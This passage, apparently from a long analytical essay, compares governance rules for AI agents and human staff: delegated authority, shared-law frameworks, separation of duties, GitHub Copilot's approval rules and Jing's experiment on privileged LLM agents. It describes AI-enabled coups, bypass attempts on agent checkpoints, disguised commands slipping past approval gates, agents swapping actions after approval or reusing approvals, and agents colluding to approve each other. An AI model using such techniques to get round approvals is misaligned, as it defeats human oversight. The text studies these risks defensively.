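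The soldiers in Seoul could each decide for themselves, whereas copies of one model will tend to comply or refuse together. A director who finds wording that gets one copy to comply can probably use it on all of them. Anthropic notes that Claude's errors can repeat across conversations, and it doesn't rely on refusal alone. It says it also has internal mechanisms to prevent its own official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and these mechanisms limit what people can do.

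One reply to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong suggests that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. If so, limits on human commanders also protect against the agents. Another reply, on the Alignment Forum, imagines a "cynical world" in which leaders guard against AI-enabled coups by installing their own allies to supervise the laboratories. The commenter offered this as food for thought and did not endorse it, but the concern is fair, because a rule that binds powerful people gives some power to whoever administers it.

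Concentrated power also does not necessarily lead to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone predicting a catastrophe must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available correction mechanisms fail. In the director's case, those mechanisms are the auditor and the bank's fraud department, which would have a decent chance of catching the invented supplier within a year. The amplified-power argument is therefore strongest where the harm would be complete, or the correctors powerless, before anyone could act, which could well be true of a coup but is much less likely with a fake invoice.

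### The case for binding only agents

Both arguments work only if nothing else already restrains the person well enough. People who would bind only agents can accept nearly everything above but hold that existing restraints on the person are enough.

Most of the material here comes from *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They start from the premise that a person can hold authority through a role, a contract or the law, but an automated system can only exercise authority that a principal has granted it. On this view, the limits on Ana's agent are conditions that Ana or the firm attached when granting it authority, and it would be odd if those conditions also bound whoever set them.

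Bucci and Lu also point out that organisations have traditionally assumed that anyone given authority can interpret an ambiguous instruction, ask what it means or decline to act. Software can't capture everything a principal meant when granting authority. A credential can record that its holder may pay invoices, but it will usually omit the purposes and understandings that came with the permission. Bucci and Lu present this as a problem for governing machines, but it supports an even stronger objection to applying the same rules to people and agents. An agent may have nothing better to go on than the policy's incomplete version of what the principal meant, whereas Ana knows why the firm has the rule. When software enforces the incomplete version on her, it overrides her fuller understanding.

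People also work under restraints that agents do not. Bucci and Lu write that in human organisations, rules, professional norms and personal accountability keep what people can do separate from what they are allowed to do. Designers have to build that separation into machines, or the system will act to the limit of what it can do. Ana has a contract, colleagues, a reputation and a mortgage to think about, and the firm cannot use any of these to restrain an agent. A hard block therefore adds a lot of safety when it applies to the agent and rather less when it applies to Ana. It also does more harm in her case, because she is the one who would have noticed that the rule was wrong.

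This is a good argument, but parts of it prove less than they seem to. Ana's authority is also delegated by the firm, which can attach whatever conditions it likes. Bucci and Lu themselves say that the conditions on a grant apply to an automated delegate just as they would to a human one in the same role, and that automation changes how an organisation must enforce them. Their report thus supports enforcing rules differently for people, but not giving people different rules.

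People and automated systems also differ less in judgement than they once did. Bucci and Lu describe automated systems as acting as far as their rules permit, but Anthropic, in its constitution, asks Claude to raise concerns, seek clarification or decline when a task looks wrong. An agent can therefore exercise some of the judgement that once had to come from people. Anthropic is also cautious about Claude's judgement, because Claude often lacks context, can't always check what it is told and may be dealing with someone who is trying to deceive it.

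Norms restrain only people who accept them or fear the consequences of breaking them. Firms introduced second signatures because some employees did neither. Norms are also hard for outsiders to observe. Carla's firm can't inspect Ana's training or conscience, so it may want assurance that only an enforced rule can give.

### Frameworks that govern only agents

Many recent designs nevertheless leave people as they are. The clearest is Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, from Huawei. They add rules for agents on top of a firm's existing access policy without rewriting the part that applies to people. For a shared folder, the combined rule comes to this:

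```
may view  =  people whom the existing policy allows
             OR ( agents working within the folder's scope
                  AND agents to whom such a person has delegated )
```

In Ibrahim and Li's example, a user called Bob can view a folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can open the folder only while the delegation is valid and it has an active session in the right part of the organisation. When the hour ends, the agent loses access but Bob keeps his. Ibrahim and Li prove that adding these rules for agents preserves existing human permissions, so a firm could install them without disrupting its staff's work.

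In this design, limits on people also apply to their agents, because an agent needs a person with access at the start of its chain. The same is true in Silverlock's model. Limits on an agent don't apply to the person it acts for, so a firm that limited Ana's agent through such an overlay would leave Ana's own access unchanged.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, check each action an agent proposes against the authority delegated to it, a set of rules signed by its owner, and a description of what the action does on the site. They apply the strictest of the three results. They define a successful attack as an action that the site accepts as authorised but that falls outside the owner's intent. If Ana is the owner and intends to pay the invoice alone, her payment is not an attack under this definition. The design protects owners from their agents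 but does not address misconduct by owners, although a site's rules could still stop her.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, puts a mandatory checkpoint between an agent's reasoning and any real effect, because agents propose actions faster than people can approve or audit them. The paper treats people as approvers of the actions that the checkpoint defers. In Fatmi's tests, attempts to bypass the checkpoint by calling a tool directly, using a different software route or reusing an old authorisation all failed. The tests did not include the simplest bypass, in which a person does the job by hand after the checkpoint has blocked it. If the payment system accepted only payments that carry the checkpoint's signed authorisation, it would have to refuse payments Ana makes by hand as well, or provide a separate route for her.

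These designs show that governing only agents is common and technically convenient. They are weaker evidence that it is right, because none includes a real argument that people should be exempt from the rules. Ibrahim and Li want to avoid rewriting policies that already work, Fatmi wants a check that keeps up with machines, and both are good reasons to begin with agents.

### Which rules should cover people

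The case for binding people as well as agents is strongest when the outcome is bad whoever causes it, when it is hard to undo, and when the software has access to the facts that decide the matter. Requiring a second approval for large payments meets these conditions, as does a rule against deleting the firm's only backup. Screening on a hiring marketplace does too, and a version that covered only agents could hardly work.

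Even a firm that wants to bind only agents needs at least one enforced rule for people, covering who may change an agent's limits. If Ana can edit her agent's rules whenever they get in her way, she can switch off every agent-only rule the firm has. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the owner's signing key, which in effect relies on some control over people. The amplified-power argument implies that rules about who may change limits should be strictest for the people who command the most agents.

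The case for binding only agents is strongest for short-lived credentials, ratchets and other measures that respond to how agents work. It is also strong for rules with vague terms, such as "don't send anything misleading to a supplier". Software will apply such a rule crudely. The firm may accept many wrong refusals of an agent's requests for the sake of safety, but it would do better to talk to Ana than to have software refuse hers.

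Many agent rules also exist to hand a decision to a person. If agents must pass every unusual complaint to Ana, banning Ana from deciding them too would leave nobody who could. A rule that binds both people and agents has to name somebody else who can decide, as the payment rule does with its second person.

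## Rules shared by several organisations

Exempting Ana from a rule is easiest to defend inside her own firm, which hired her, trains her and can dismiss her. The supplier can do none of this. If she cancels the laptop order after the van has left, or changes the quantity on the shared order record and insists it was always ten, the supplier can complain to her employer, stop selling to it or sue, though suing would cost more than the laptops. The buying firm has the same problem with Carla, who could mark an order as delivered when it wasn't. Nobody at Ana's firm chose Carla or knows whether her manager has warned her about this before.

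A rule that covered only agents would not apply to Carla when it mattered most, because she works by hand when an order has already gone wrong. In deals between firms, one side is also often a person, so an agent-only rule would bind only the other side. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of Pactum, whose agents negotiate with human suppliers for the retailer Walmart. In freight, HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with carriers who are mostly human.

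Firms have always traded without controlling each other's staff, relying mostly on contracts and reputation. These work less well when the parties barely know each other or when each order is too small to be worth a dispute.

### Enforcement among strangers

*Law-Governed Interaction* (Minsky and Ungureanu, 2000) gives the general argument for enforcement. A close-knit group can do without it, because a designer can build every member to follow the rules, much as birds are born knowing how to fly in formation. The members of an open group come from different makers, join and leave, and may be numerous, so they have little reason to trust one another to follow a policy unless some mechanism compels them all to.

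The argument depends on the members being unable to inspect or correct one another, whether or not they are software. Ana and Carla's firms fit that description fairly well. The argument is weaker for two firms that have dealt happily with each other for ten years than for a marketplace with hundreds of buyers.

The obvious way to enforce shared rules is to send every message through a central coordinator. Minsky and Ungureanu object that the coordinator becomes a bottleneck as the group grows, and that everything stops if it fails. Competing firms would also have to agree on who runs it.

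### A common law and a controller for each member

Their alternative, Law-Governed Interaction (LGI), gives the group one law and each member a separate program, called a controller, that applies it. A member can be a program or a person, and Minsky and Ungureanu call both "agents". Their software had one interface for Java programs and another, in a web browser, for people.

If Ana joined such a group, the system would work like this:

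1. Ana obtains a controller, which can enforce any law, and asks the group's "secretary" program to admit her. The secretary may check her password. It then sends the controller the law and her starting control state.
2. The control state holds facts about Ana that the law uses, such as her role or her remaining budget. Ana can't edit it. Only her controller can, and only as the law directs.
3. When Ana sends a message, it goes to her controller, which works out a ruling. This is a list of operations, such as updating her control state, forwarding the message or altering it on the way. If the list is empty, the message has no effect.
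4. A forwarded message goes to the recipient's controller with a fingerprint of the law (a "hash", a short code computed from its text). The recipient's controller accepts the message only if the fingerprint matches its own law. It then makes a second ruling, on the message's arrival, and normally delivers it.

Each ruling depends only on an event, such as a message, and on one member's control state, so the controllers don't need to consult a central machine.

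### A budget of eight queries

Minsky and Ungureanu's running example is a database that many clients share. To stop some of them from using it all up, each query costs one unit of budget. A "regulator" issues the units, and clients can pass them to each other. In plain words, the main rule is:

```
when a member sends a query:
    if the member's budget is above 0:
        reduce the budget by 1
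        forward the query to the database
```

Suppose the supplier opens its stock database to the buying firm on these terms and acts as regulator. Ana and her agent are both members and start with no permissions.

| Event | Ana's budget | Agent's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier gives Ana 3 units and her agent 5 | 3 | 5 | Both can send queries |
| Ana asks how many laptops are in stock | 2 | 5 | The query goes through |
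| The agent sends six queries | 2 | 0 | Five go through and the sixth has no effect |
| Ana passes 2 units to her agent | 0 | 2 | The agent can send queries again |
| Ana sends another query | 0 | 2 | The query has no effect |

The supplier issued eight units, so Ana and her agent can send at most eight queries between them, however they divide the units. The law restricts Ana exactly as it restricts her agent. As printed, it prescribes nothing for a query without budget, so Ana wouldn't learn why her last query vanished. A law meant for people would need another rule that sends an explanation.

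A later version of the law adds a duty to return unused budget after a period without queries, such as ten seconds. The controller carries out this duty itself by setting the member's budget to zero and returning the units to the regulator. This works on people as well as programs because the budget exists only in the controller. The same wording applies to both, but ten seconds is a long time for a program. Ana would lose her units while reading the first answer, so she could hardly use the database.

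### Joining, and trusting the controllers

Nobody has to join an LGI group, and enforcement ensures only that messages sent under the law comply with it. However, Minsky and Ungureanu point out that if the database accepts only messages sent under the law, anyone who wants to use the database must accept the law. As an employee, Ana has even less choice, because her firm decides whether to join and she then has to use the system to do her job. The supplier has no authority over Ana, but it can bind her because it controls something she needs.

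The supplier must still be able to trust Ana's controller. Minsky and Ungureanu mainly consider accidental breaches, such as those caused by a bug or by ignorance of the law, for which a controller on the member's own machine is good enough. If a firm might tamper with its controllers, a trusted authority has to certify them or run them elsewhere, and the controllers have to sign their messages. A matching fingerprint doesn't protect against tampering, because a tampered controller could send the right fingerprint and apply a different law.

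Remote controllers slow messages down. On Minsky and Ungureanu's assumed timings, a long-distance message that would take 100 milliseconds without controllers takes about 102 with controllers on the members' own machines and about 302 with remote ones. Their working controllers were slower than assumed, taking 3.5 milliseconds per ruling instead of one. Ana would barely notice the extra fifth of a second, but it could matter to agents that exchange thousands of messages.

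### Justifying an action with other people's statements

An LGI controller has to rule on each message before it takes effect. In *JustAct*, Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025) describe a framework in which participants can act first and let others check afterwards. They designed it for settings such as hospitals and research institutes that process medical records together under rules that can themselves be confidential. For example, a rule that a certain cancer file may be used only with Pam's consent reveals that Pam has cancer. The organisations therefore can't send every rule to everyone.

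JustAct divides policy information into agreements and statements. Agreements are few, change rarely and are known to all participants. Statements are rules or facts that any participant can issue, marked with the author's name, and send only to those who need them. Someone who wants to act collects a justification, consisting of one agreement and whatever statements the action relies on. The action is permitted if it passes three tests:

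- It is *valid*, meaning that the combined rules in the justification do not produce an error. Authors forbid things by writing rules that produce one.
- It is *sourced*, meaning that the authors named in the justification really did issue those statements.
- It is *based* on an agreement that is in force when the action takes place.

Esterhuyse and colleagues tried this on an existing system for medical data, using real institutions but invented behaviour. In their example, an analyst named Amy wants to know how many patients a hospital has. Under the agreement, whoever controls some data can veto any task that reads it or anything derived from it. The hospital runs the count itself and then issues a statement that Amy may read the total. She could have tried to read it earlier, but everyone who checked would have found that the agreement forbade it.

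Another participant, Dan, issues a statement that he too controls the patient data. His statement has no effect because nobody has a reason to include it in a justification. The hospital's claim to control the data works because it is in the same statement that makes the data available, so anyone who wants the data has to accept the claim. As with the stock database, participants get their conditions accepted by attaching them to something others need, or by having them written into the agreement.

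An auditor who receives an action and its justification can apply all three tests without seeing every other statement in the system, and every auditor will reach the same answer. Esterhuyse and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof that no later statement or change of agreement can retrospectively forbid an action that was permitted at the time. The auditor usually has to read the statements in the justification, including confidential ones, so the parties may need an auditor they all trust.

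The JustAct prototype lets participants take forbidden actions and logs everything. Before releasing data to a participant, it checks that they have declared an action with that effect and that the action cites statements that exist, but it doesn't check whether the action is permitted. This was a choice made for the prototype, and another system built on JustAct could block forbidden actions. JustAct has no general way to require anyone to act by a deadline, which LGI can do when a controller is able to carry out the duty.

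In JustAct, Esterhuyse and colleagues use "agent" for both human users and automated services, and apply the same standard of permission to both. In their trial, Amy is an agent herself, while a single agent represents the hospital and all its staff. If that agent broke a rule, the hospital could be identified from the log, but it would then have to find out which employee was responsible.

### Changing an order under each design

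Suppose the two firms agree that nobody may change the quantity on a confirmed order without consent from someone at the other firm. Ana wants to cut order 71 from twelve laptops to ten.

Under LGI, Carla sends Ana a message consenting to ten laptops on order 71. Carla's controller forwards it because her control state identifies her as the supplier's representative. Ana's controller then adds the consent to Ana's control state, which Ana can't do herself. When Ana sends the change to the order record, her controller finds the matching consent, forwards the change and deletes the consent so that she can't use it again. If Carla hasn't consented, or Ana enters nine laptops, Ana's message has no effect. Ana's agent has its own control state, so the law also has to specify whether Carla's consent to Ana covers the agent.

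Under JustAct, the agreement might contain this rule, written in the style of the language that Esterhuyse and colleagues use:

```
error if ana changes (order 71)
      and not carla says (ana may change (order 71)).
```

Carla issues the statement and Ana includes it in her justification. If Ana makes the change without the statement, a system like the prototype doesn't block the change, but the log shows that she made it and that her justification fails. The supplier still can't discipline her, but it can send the log to her employer, which can run the same check, get the same result and reprimand her. Esterhuyse and colleagues also suggest that participants could exclude a rule-breaker from future dealings.

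Blocking seems better for changes that are hard to undo, such as cancelling laptops that the supplier has already built to order. A log may be enough for a change in quantity that Carla can reverse the next morning, if somebody reads the log.

### When the two firms' rules disagree

Each firm will also have rules of its own. For example, the buying firm might let its purchasing staff change a delivery address until the goods arrive, while the supplier forbids any change once the goods have left the warehouse. The laptops are on the van when Ana learns that the office they are going to has closed. She tries to change the address in the supplier's system, which rejects the change.

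Her firm's permission doesn't help her, because it means only that her own firm has no objection. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, makes this the general principle of a proposed standard for agents that deal with other organisations. An agent carries a signed grant listing what it may do and within what limits. The organisation that receives a request can narrow the grant with its own rules but cannot widen it. In one example, an insurer's agent may settle car claims for between 500 and 5,000 dollars. A repair firm's system accepts the agent's request to settle for 3,200 dollars, after also checking for a case number that the repair firm requires. The same system must refuse a settlement of 7,500 dollars, even if the repair firm would accept the money. If a job needs several grants and their limits are incompatible, the request is also refused.

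So whichever firm forbids the action prevails, and the firms accept this when they adopt the standard. Other designs settle the matter elsewhere. KAoS can rank rules by author, but two independent firms would first have to agree on the ranking. An LGI group has only one law, so its members have to resolve their differences before they write it. (Controllers with different laws reject each other's messages, and Minsky and Ungureanu left communication between groups to a later paper.)

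Under JustAct, the agreement determines whose objections count. In the medical trial, a research institute regretted supplying software without keeping control over its use, and the hospital found it a nuisance to authorise every use of a harmless total. They negotiated a new agreement that satisfied both. Earlier actions were still judged under the old agreement, so the change did not turn any of them into violations.

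Refusing whenever the rules disagree is safe for many payments and disclosures, but it isn't neutral, because it lets whatever is already happening continue. In Ana's case, the van carries on to a closed office, which costs the supplier little if the contract makes the buyer pay for a second delivery. Refusing also doesn't resolve conflicting duties. If Ana's firm *required* her to redirect goods from closed offices, the supplier's refusal would leave her in breach of that rule.

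People have to settle disagreements over what a shared rule means, preferably before they arise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that a shared agreement should define terms such as "place order" and specify whose interpretation is authoritative in a dispute. Otherwise each firm can maintain that its own agent acted correctly, and no one fixes the problem.

### Authority that is out of date or loses its context

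Two firms can agree on every rule and still go wrong because one of them lacks a fact that a rule depends on. In an example from *Risks and Controls*, a company authorises its agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars on server hardware. Partway through the negotiation, which takes a few days, the manager realises that the limit should have been 10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The seller then relies on a commitment that the buyer had already ruled out, and the buyer can't simply cancel it.

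The remedies are for the agent to seek confirmation before it commits and for the marketplace to allow a cooling-off period. Both would also help people. Ana could read her limit on Monday and sign on Thursday without knowing that it had changed, though her manager could tell her in person.

The same word can also mean different things at different firms. "Authorised" on an order might mean to Ana's firm that Ben has approved the budget, and to the supplier that it should start building laptops. Each firm's software would apply that firm's meaning, and neither would report an error. Data passed between firms can also lose the conditions attached to it, such as a customer's consent or a promise of confidentiality, and the sender can't take the data back once the other firm has it.

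*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) looks at the same problem along a chain of agents. A system can check authority when a job starts, each time an agent reads data, or just before it delivers the result. Checking only at the start may let an agent read data that somebody has since restricted. Checking at every read can stop a job halfway, and checking at the end can waste all the work.

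Tallam, who works for the software company Kamiwaza AI, also reports a fault on a commercial platform. When the platform failed to tie a user's session to one workspace, it silently continued with a general login. The user was properly logged in but could reach material outside that workspace. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail if the connection to the workspace failed. A single case doesn't show how common such failures are, but this one shows that lost context can widen a person's access as well as an agent's, even without an attacker.

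Madhira advises firms not to pass authority across organisational boundaries by default. A chain of signatures can prove where authority came from, but not who controlled the computer that used it or which firm's policies and safeguards applied there. A break-in at one firm could also expose authority that came from another. Instead, each firm should authorise its own agents, which then request services from one another. In the purchase, the supplier's agent sends an invoice and Ana's agent pays it, so the supplier's agent never gets the right to draw money from the buyer's account. The same reasoning applies to people. Ana shouldn't lend Carla her login to correct an order, even to save time.

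### Which of these proposals cover people

LGI and JustAct can bind Ana and Carla directly, because both treat people and software as the same kind of participant. The 2026 work gives people narrower roles. Under Madhira's standard, a person can issue a grant, but only an agent can hold one. If Ana contacts the supplier's system herself, she has no grant, so only the supplier's own rules can stop her.

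*Risks and Controls* explicitly excludes failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. Its suggestions for shared logs and cooling-off periods would still be useful if Ana cancelled an order by hand, but it doesn't examine that case.

Tallam considers people mainly as recipients of information. In one example, an analyst asks several agents for a summary of a company's liabilities, and a relevant memo is in a workspace that the retrieval agent can't enter. The system has to decide whether the analyst may see the combined result, and must not present a partial summary as complete. These requirements limit what a person can learn through agents, but not what the person does without them.

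## Requiring two people when an agent does the work

Requiring Carla's consent to a changed order and Ben's approval of a large payment are both examples of separation of duties, which splits a sensitive task between different people. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) describes the purpose as discouraging fraud, because a thief then needs an accomplice, who may refuse or tell someone.

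An agent complicates this, because it gives one person a second name in the system.

### Separate roles and separate steps

The usual source for the idea in computer security is a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson, which compared commercial and military security. They wanted a firm's records to match what happened in the world, so that a payment for laptops corresponds to laptops that somebody received. Software can't normally check this directly, so Clark and Wilson proposed splitting each operation into parts and having a different person carry out each part. If one person invents a delivery, a colleague who should have seen it can then notice that it never happened.

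A firm can apply this rule in a static or a dynamic form. Under the static form, nobody may be both a requester and an approver. Ben is an approver, so he can never request anything. Under the dynamic form, he can hold both roles but can't perform both steps of the same task, so he may request a chair if somebody else approves it.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, express the static form as a number: the permissions needed for a sensitive task must be spread so that at least so many users have to cooperate to complete it. The dynamic form of the payment rule is a constraint on each payment *p* above 10,000 euros:

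```
approver(p) ≠ requester(p)
```

In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland argued that real firms mostly want the dynamic form. In their example, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. When invoices pile up, an idle purchasing officer will enter a few, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But an officer never verifies an invoice that he entered himself. As customers, Nash and Poland would have found it "exceedingly unhelpful" if a supervisor refused to answer a query because supervisors may not do clerical work.

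To enforce this, the system gives each invoice a label with one space for each step, and writes the user's name in the space when the step is done. Before anyone performs a step, the system checks that the user may do that kind of work, that the invoice is ready for it, and that the user's name isn't already in another space. If someone changes the invoice in a way that invalidates an earlier step, the system clears that step's space and somebody has to do the step again.

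"Dynamic" is a loose word, though. Simon and Zurko found several rules under that name, and they allow Ben quite different things:

| Rule | What Ben may do |
|---|---|
| Static | Hold only one of the two roles |
| Simple dynamic | Hold both roles, but not use them at the same time |
| Object-based | Use both roles, but never act twice on the same payment |
| Operational | Hold several roles, if together they don't cover every step of a payment |
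| History-based | Do any of the steps, but not all of them on the same payment |

Under the simple dynamic rule, Ben could still request a payment as a purchaser, switch roles and approve it as finance officer. The object-based rule prevents that but also stops him from correcting a typing error in his own request. Simon and Zurko prefer the history-based rule because it avoids both problems. But if a payment has three steps, that rule lets one person do two of them, so a firm that needs different people to do two particular steps should name those steps in the rule.

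The history-based rule can also cover a collection of targets. This matters when a rule has a threshold, because an invoice for 14,000 euros can be split into two payments of 7,000. An agent trying to get the laptops delivered might well do this without any harmful intent. The firm has to define "one task" so that both payments count together.

### One person, two identities

Suppose Ana's agent requests the 14,000-euro payment and Ana approves it. The requester and the approver have different names, so the constraint holds and the payment goes through, even though only one person has decided anything.

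Ana's check protects the firm against the agent's mistakes. She may notice that the agent has picked the wrong supplier, and she is probably better placed to notice than Ben. But her check does nothing about her own mistakes or her brother's company, which were the reasons for having a second person.

Giving an agent its own identity is good practice, but it lets Ana satisfy the two-person rule by herself, because the system treats her and her agent as two different people. If the agent had used Ana's login, the system would have identified Ana on both sides and refused.

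The repair is the assumption already built into the firm's payment rule, which counts an agent's act as its principal's:

```
principal(approver(p)) ≠ principal(requester(p))
```

`principal` returns the person an agent acts for, or the same person if it is given a person. If Ana's agent hands the job to a second agent, the system follows the chain back to Ana.

Simon and Zurko asked for something close to this in 1997. They used "principal" differently, for the authenticated identity through which a user acts, and one user could have several. They wrote that duties must be separated "between users, not just principals", so an administrator should be able to group all of a user's identities before defining who may hold a role. An agent isn't quite another login, since it chooses actions by itself, but this difference doesn't change how many people are involved.

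This fix should apply only to rules that require two people. Under other rules, the agent should remain a separate subject with narrower rights than Ana's, and the log should record both names.

A two-person rule written for people can easily let an agent and its owner count as two people. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls which documents an organisation's agents may rely on. In its governed mode, the author of a version of a document can't publish it, even if the author is an authorised reviewer. The system enforces this in the interface through which every program changes a document's status, so a fault in a program's screens can't bypass it. In the default mode the rule is off, and an author can publish alone. The paper leaves agent identity and proof of ownership to later work. Read literally, the rule compares two names, so an agent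 could write a document under its own name and its owner could publish it.

Tracing a payment back to a person is sometimes hard. Colleagues in a purchasing department might share one agent. If Ana starts a purchase and Dina then tells the agent to order a more expensive laptop, both have shaped the payment, and the safest rule excludes both from approving it. An agent that reorders printer paper every month may have had no instructions since the person who set it up left the firm, so the system has nobody to compare with the approver. It could refuse the payment until the firm names someone responsible. That is inconvenient, but the alternative is to treat the agent itself as a person.

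The fix also works on the approving side. If Ben lets his own agent approve payments, its approvals count as Ben's, so the constraint is met when the agent approves a payment Ana requested. Two people are involved, though Ben may never have seen the invoice.

### GitHub's rule for code written by Copilot

GitHub, where developers store code and review each other's changes, has had to settle these questions for a great many users. A developer proposes a change in a "pull request", and many projects require one or more approvals before anyone merges it into the shared code. GitHub's AI agent, Copilot, can write the change after a developer assigns it a task.

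According to GitHub's 2025 documentation, *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, if a project required approvals, a developer who had assigned a task to Copilot could not approve the resulting pull request, so someone else had to. In effect, GitHub treated the developer as the author of Copilot's work.

By 2026, GitHub had changed the rule so that developers who ask Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but their approval does not count towards the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that another reviewer must approve the pull request before it is merged, so the protection is the same as before. The requester can now record that they have read the code and are happy with it. There is a small risk that a colleague will see this approval and assume that the second check has happened.

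GitHub's *Revisión de una solicitud de incorporación de cambios creada por Copilot*, a Spanish edition of the documentation from the agent's preview period, adds a rule for work that several people direct. If a project requires fresh approval of the latest changes, Copilot's pull requests need one more approval than usual. The person who started the pull request can't supply any of these approvals, but someone else who asked Copilot for the latest change can supply one. So if a project normally requires one approval, it now needs two, one of which can come from that person while the other must come from another reviewer. This handles the case of Ana and Dina well.

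All these versions assume that the approver is a person. That assumption was safe in 2025, when GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* explained that Copilot's reviews were always comments and never counted as approvals. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's full reviews to pull requests written by Copilot's coding agent, which had previously received only limited reviews. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that an administrator can let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the required number.

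The feature is off by default. An enterprise or an organisation can keep it off everywhere, and a repository's administrators can restrict the files that Copilot may approve. Its approval lapses when somebody adds new changes, as a person's would. Neither the announcement nor GitHub's guide to code review excludes pull requests that Copilot wrote. If its approval counts there as well, the number of people involved can fall to one:

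| Rules for a pull request written by Copilot | Requester's approval | Copilot's approval | People needed if one approval is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Blocked | Never given | Two |
| 2026, before September | Allowed, but doesn't count | Never counts | Two |
| Since September 2026, default setting | Allowed, but doesn't count | Not given | Two |
| Since September 2026, with the feature on | Allowed, but doesn't count | Counts | Possibly one |

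In the last row, a developer asks for a change, and Copilot both writes and approves it. Copilot's review can still find bugs, but a second person no longer has to agree to the change. A project that wants both checks could turn the feature on and require two approvals. Copilot could supply one, and the other would have to come from a colleague, because the requester's approval doesn't count.

### An experiment with four software roles

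*Separation of duties* can also mean dividing an agent's work among programs. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built such a system for agents that run commands and change files on a computer. One program plans an action. A second, the gate, checks it against fixed rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". A third carries out approved actions, and a fourth reviews the log. "Ask" means that a person must approve the action within a time limit, or the system refuses it.

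Jing first tried the simpler alternative of telling the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models from different companies judged 150 cases five times each. They let through 78% of the openly dangerous operations and about 95% of the attempts to disguise one. Depending on the model, all five answers matched in only about 50% to 70% of cases.

The full test had 313 cases, including ordinary work, dangerous commands, disguised ones, changes made after approval and deliberately broken components. This is how often the disguised attacks succeeded as Jing added protections:

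| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% |
| A gate checks the text of each command | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles, plus a sandbox | 7.7% |

The last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came entirely from a sandbox, a restriction built into the operating system that confined the agent largely to its own working folder. Dividing the roles helped a great deal, but a good part of the final safety came from this limit, which doesn't depend on who approves what. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks on a real installation, 5 of 66 had an effect, nearly the same rate, though they weren't the ones the simulation had predicted.

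The system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because the two components had different lists of permitted folders. By comparison, the most cautious of the three models, working from instructions alone, held up 1 legitimate task in 30 and let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks. The comparison is rough because the model's figures come from a smaller sample of cases.

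Some of the results apply directly to a human approver. Jing's early versions attached each approval to a description of the action, so an agent could get approval for one thing and then run another. When the system rechecked the exact file just before running it, it blocked 90% of these switches, up from 61%. An early version also let an agent reuse an old approval, and making approvals valid for only one use blocked every attempt at this. Ben's approval should likewise lapse if the payment changes, and it should work only once.

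The log also lost entries when programs wrote to it at the same time, almost 10% of them with two programs and 31% with eight. A lost entry could easily be the one that names the approver. Making the programs take turns fixed this, but each entry then took about four and a half times as long to write.

Jing tested no human approvers. The headline figures treat every "ask" as though the agent had approved its own request, so they measure how well the system does when the human check adds nothing. Jing also left out agents that conspire with one another, and quotes an industry analysis that describes this as the weak point of the whole idea, because a person can't approve their own request but agents can "by routing through each other". Comparing the agents' principals stops a payment if Ana runs both the agent that requests it and the agent that approves it, but not if the approving agent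 belongs to Ben.

### Different people and independent judgement

A constraint can establish that two approvers are different. Whether they judge independently is another question, and most of the benefit depends on it.

Suppose Ana and Ben each miss one wrong invoice in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one wrong invoice in a hundred will get past both of them. But if Ben relaxes when he sees that Ana has already checked an invoice, and so misses half of the errors she missed, one in twenty will get past both, which is five times as many. The log will look the same in either case, and even if Ben approves invoices without reading them and catches none of the errors Ana missed.

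Dishonesty can defeat the rule in the same way. If Ben owes Ana a favour, or she writes his appraisal, both signatures may reflect only one person's decision. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs an operation, so that people who plan a fraud together can't count on being picked together. If Ana has one accomplice among five possible approvers, a random choice sends her invoice to an honest colleague four times in five.

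Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device from the 1980s that banks used to produce a code proving that a payment instruction was genuine. It recognised up to twelve authorising officers, divided into a Green team and a Yellow team. Every morning a manager activated one or two officers from each team, and every instruction needed one Green and one Yellow approval. A dishonest officer therefore needed an accomplice on the other team who had also been activated that day.

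The clerks who typed in the instructions didn't have to log in. The bank held the officers responsible for checking the clerks' work, and auditors accepted this. The same arrangement is reasonable for agents. Ana's agent can type in the payment instructions, and which program prepared the payment matters less as long as two people on different teams are responsible for it.

The two-person rule works less well if the agent is one of the two officers. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so when Copilot reviews code that Copilot wrote, it may miss the same problems again. The reviewing agent also takes guidance from files in the project, such as which patterns are intentional and which parts need close scrutiny. GitHub has Copilot read those files from the branch under review so that developers can test changes to the instructions before merging them. As a result, a developer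 can change the code and edit the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request, which is like letting Ana rewrite Ben's checklist before he checks her invoice. A project could reduce the problem by requiring a person, rather than Copilot, to approve changes to the instruction files.

An agent's review can still be useful as an extra check. Reviewers based on different models would probably share fewer mistakes, and a fixed rule can catch things that every model misses. Jing found that the gate and the models failed on different kinds of cases. But an agent shouldn't replace the second person unless the firm has decided that it no longer needs one.

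### The cost in delay

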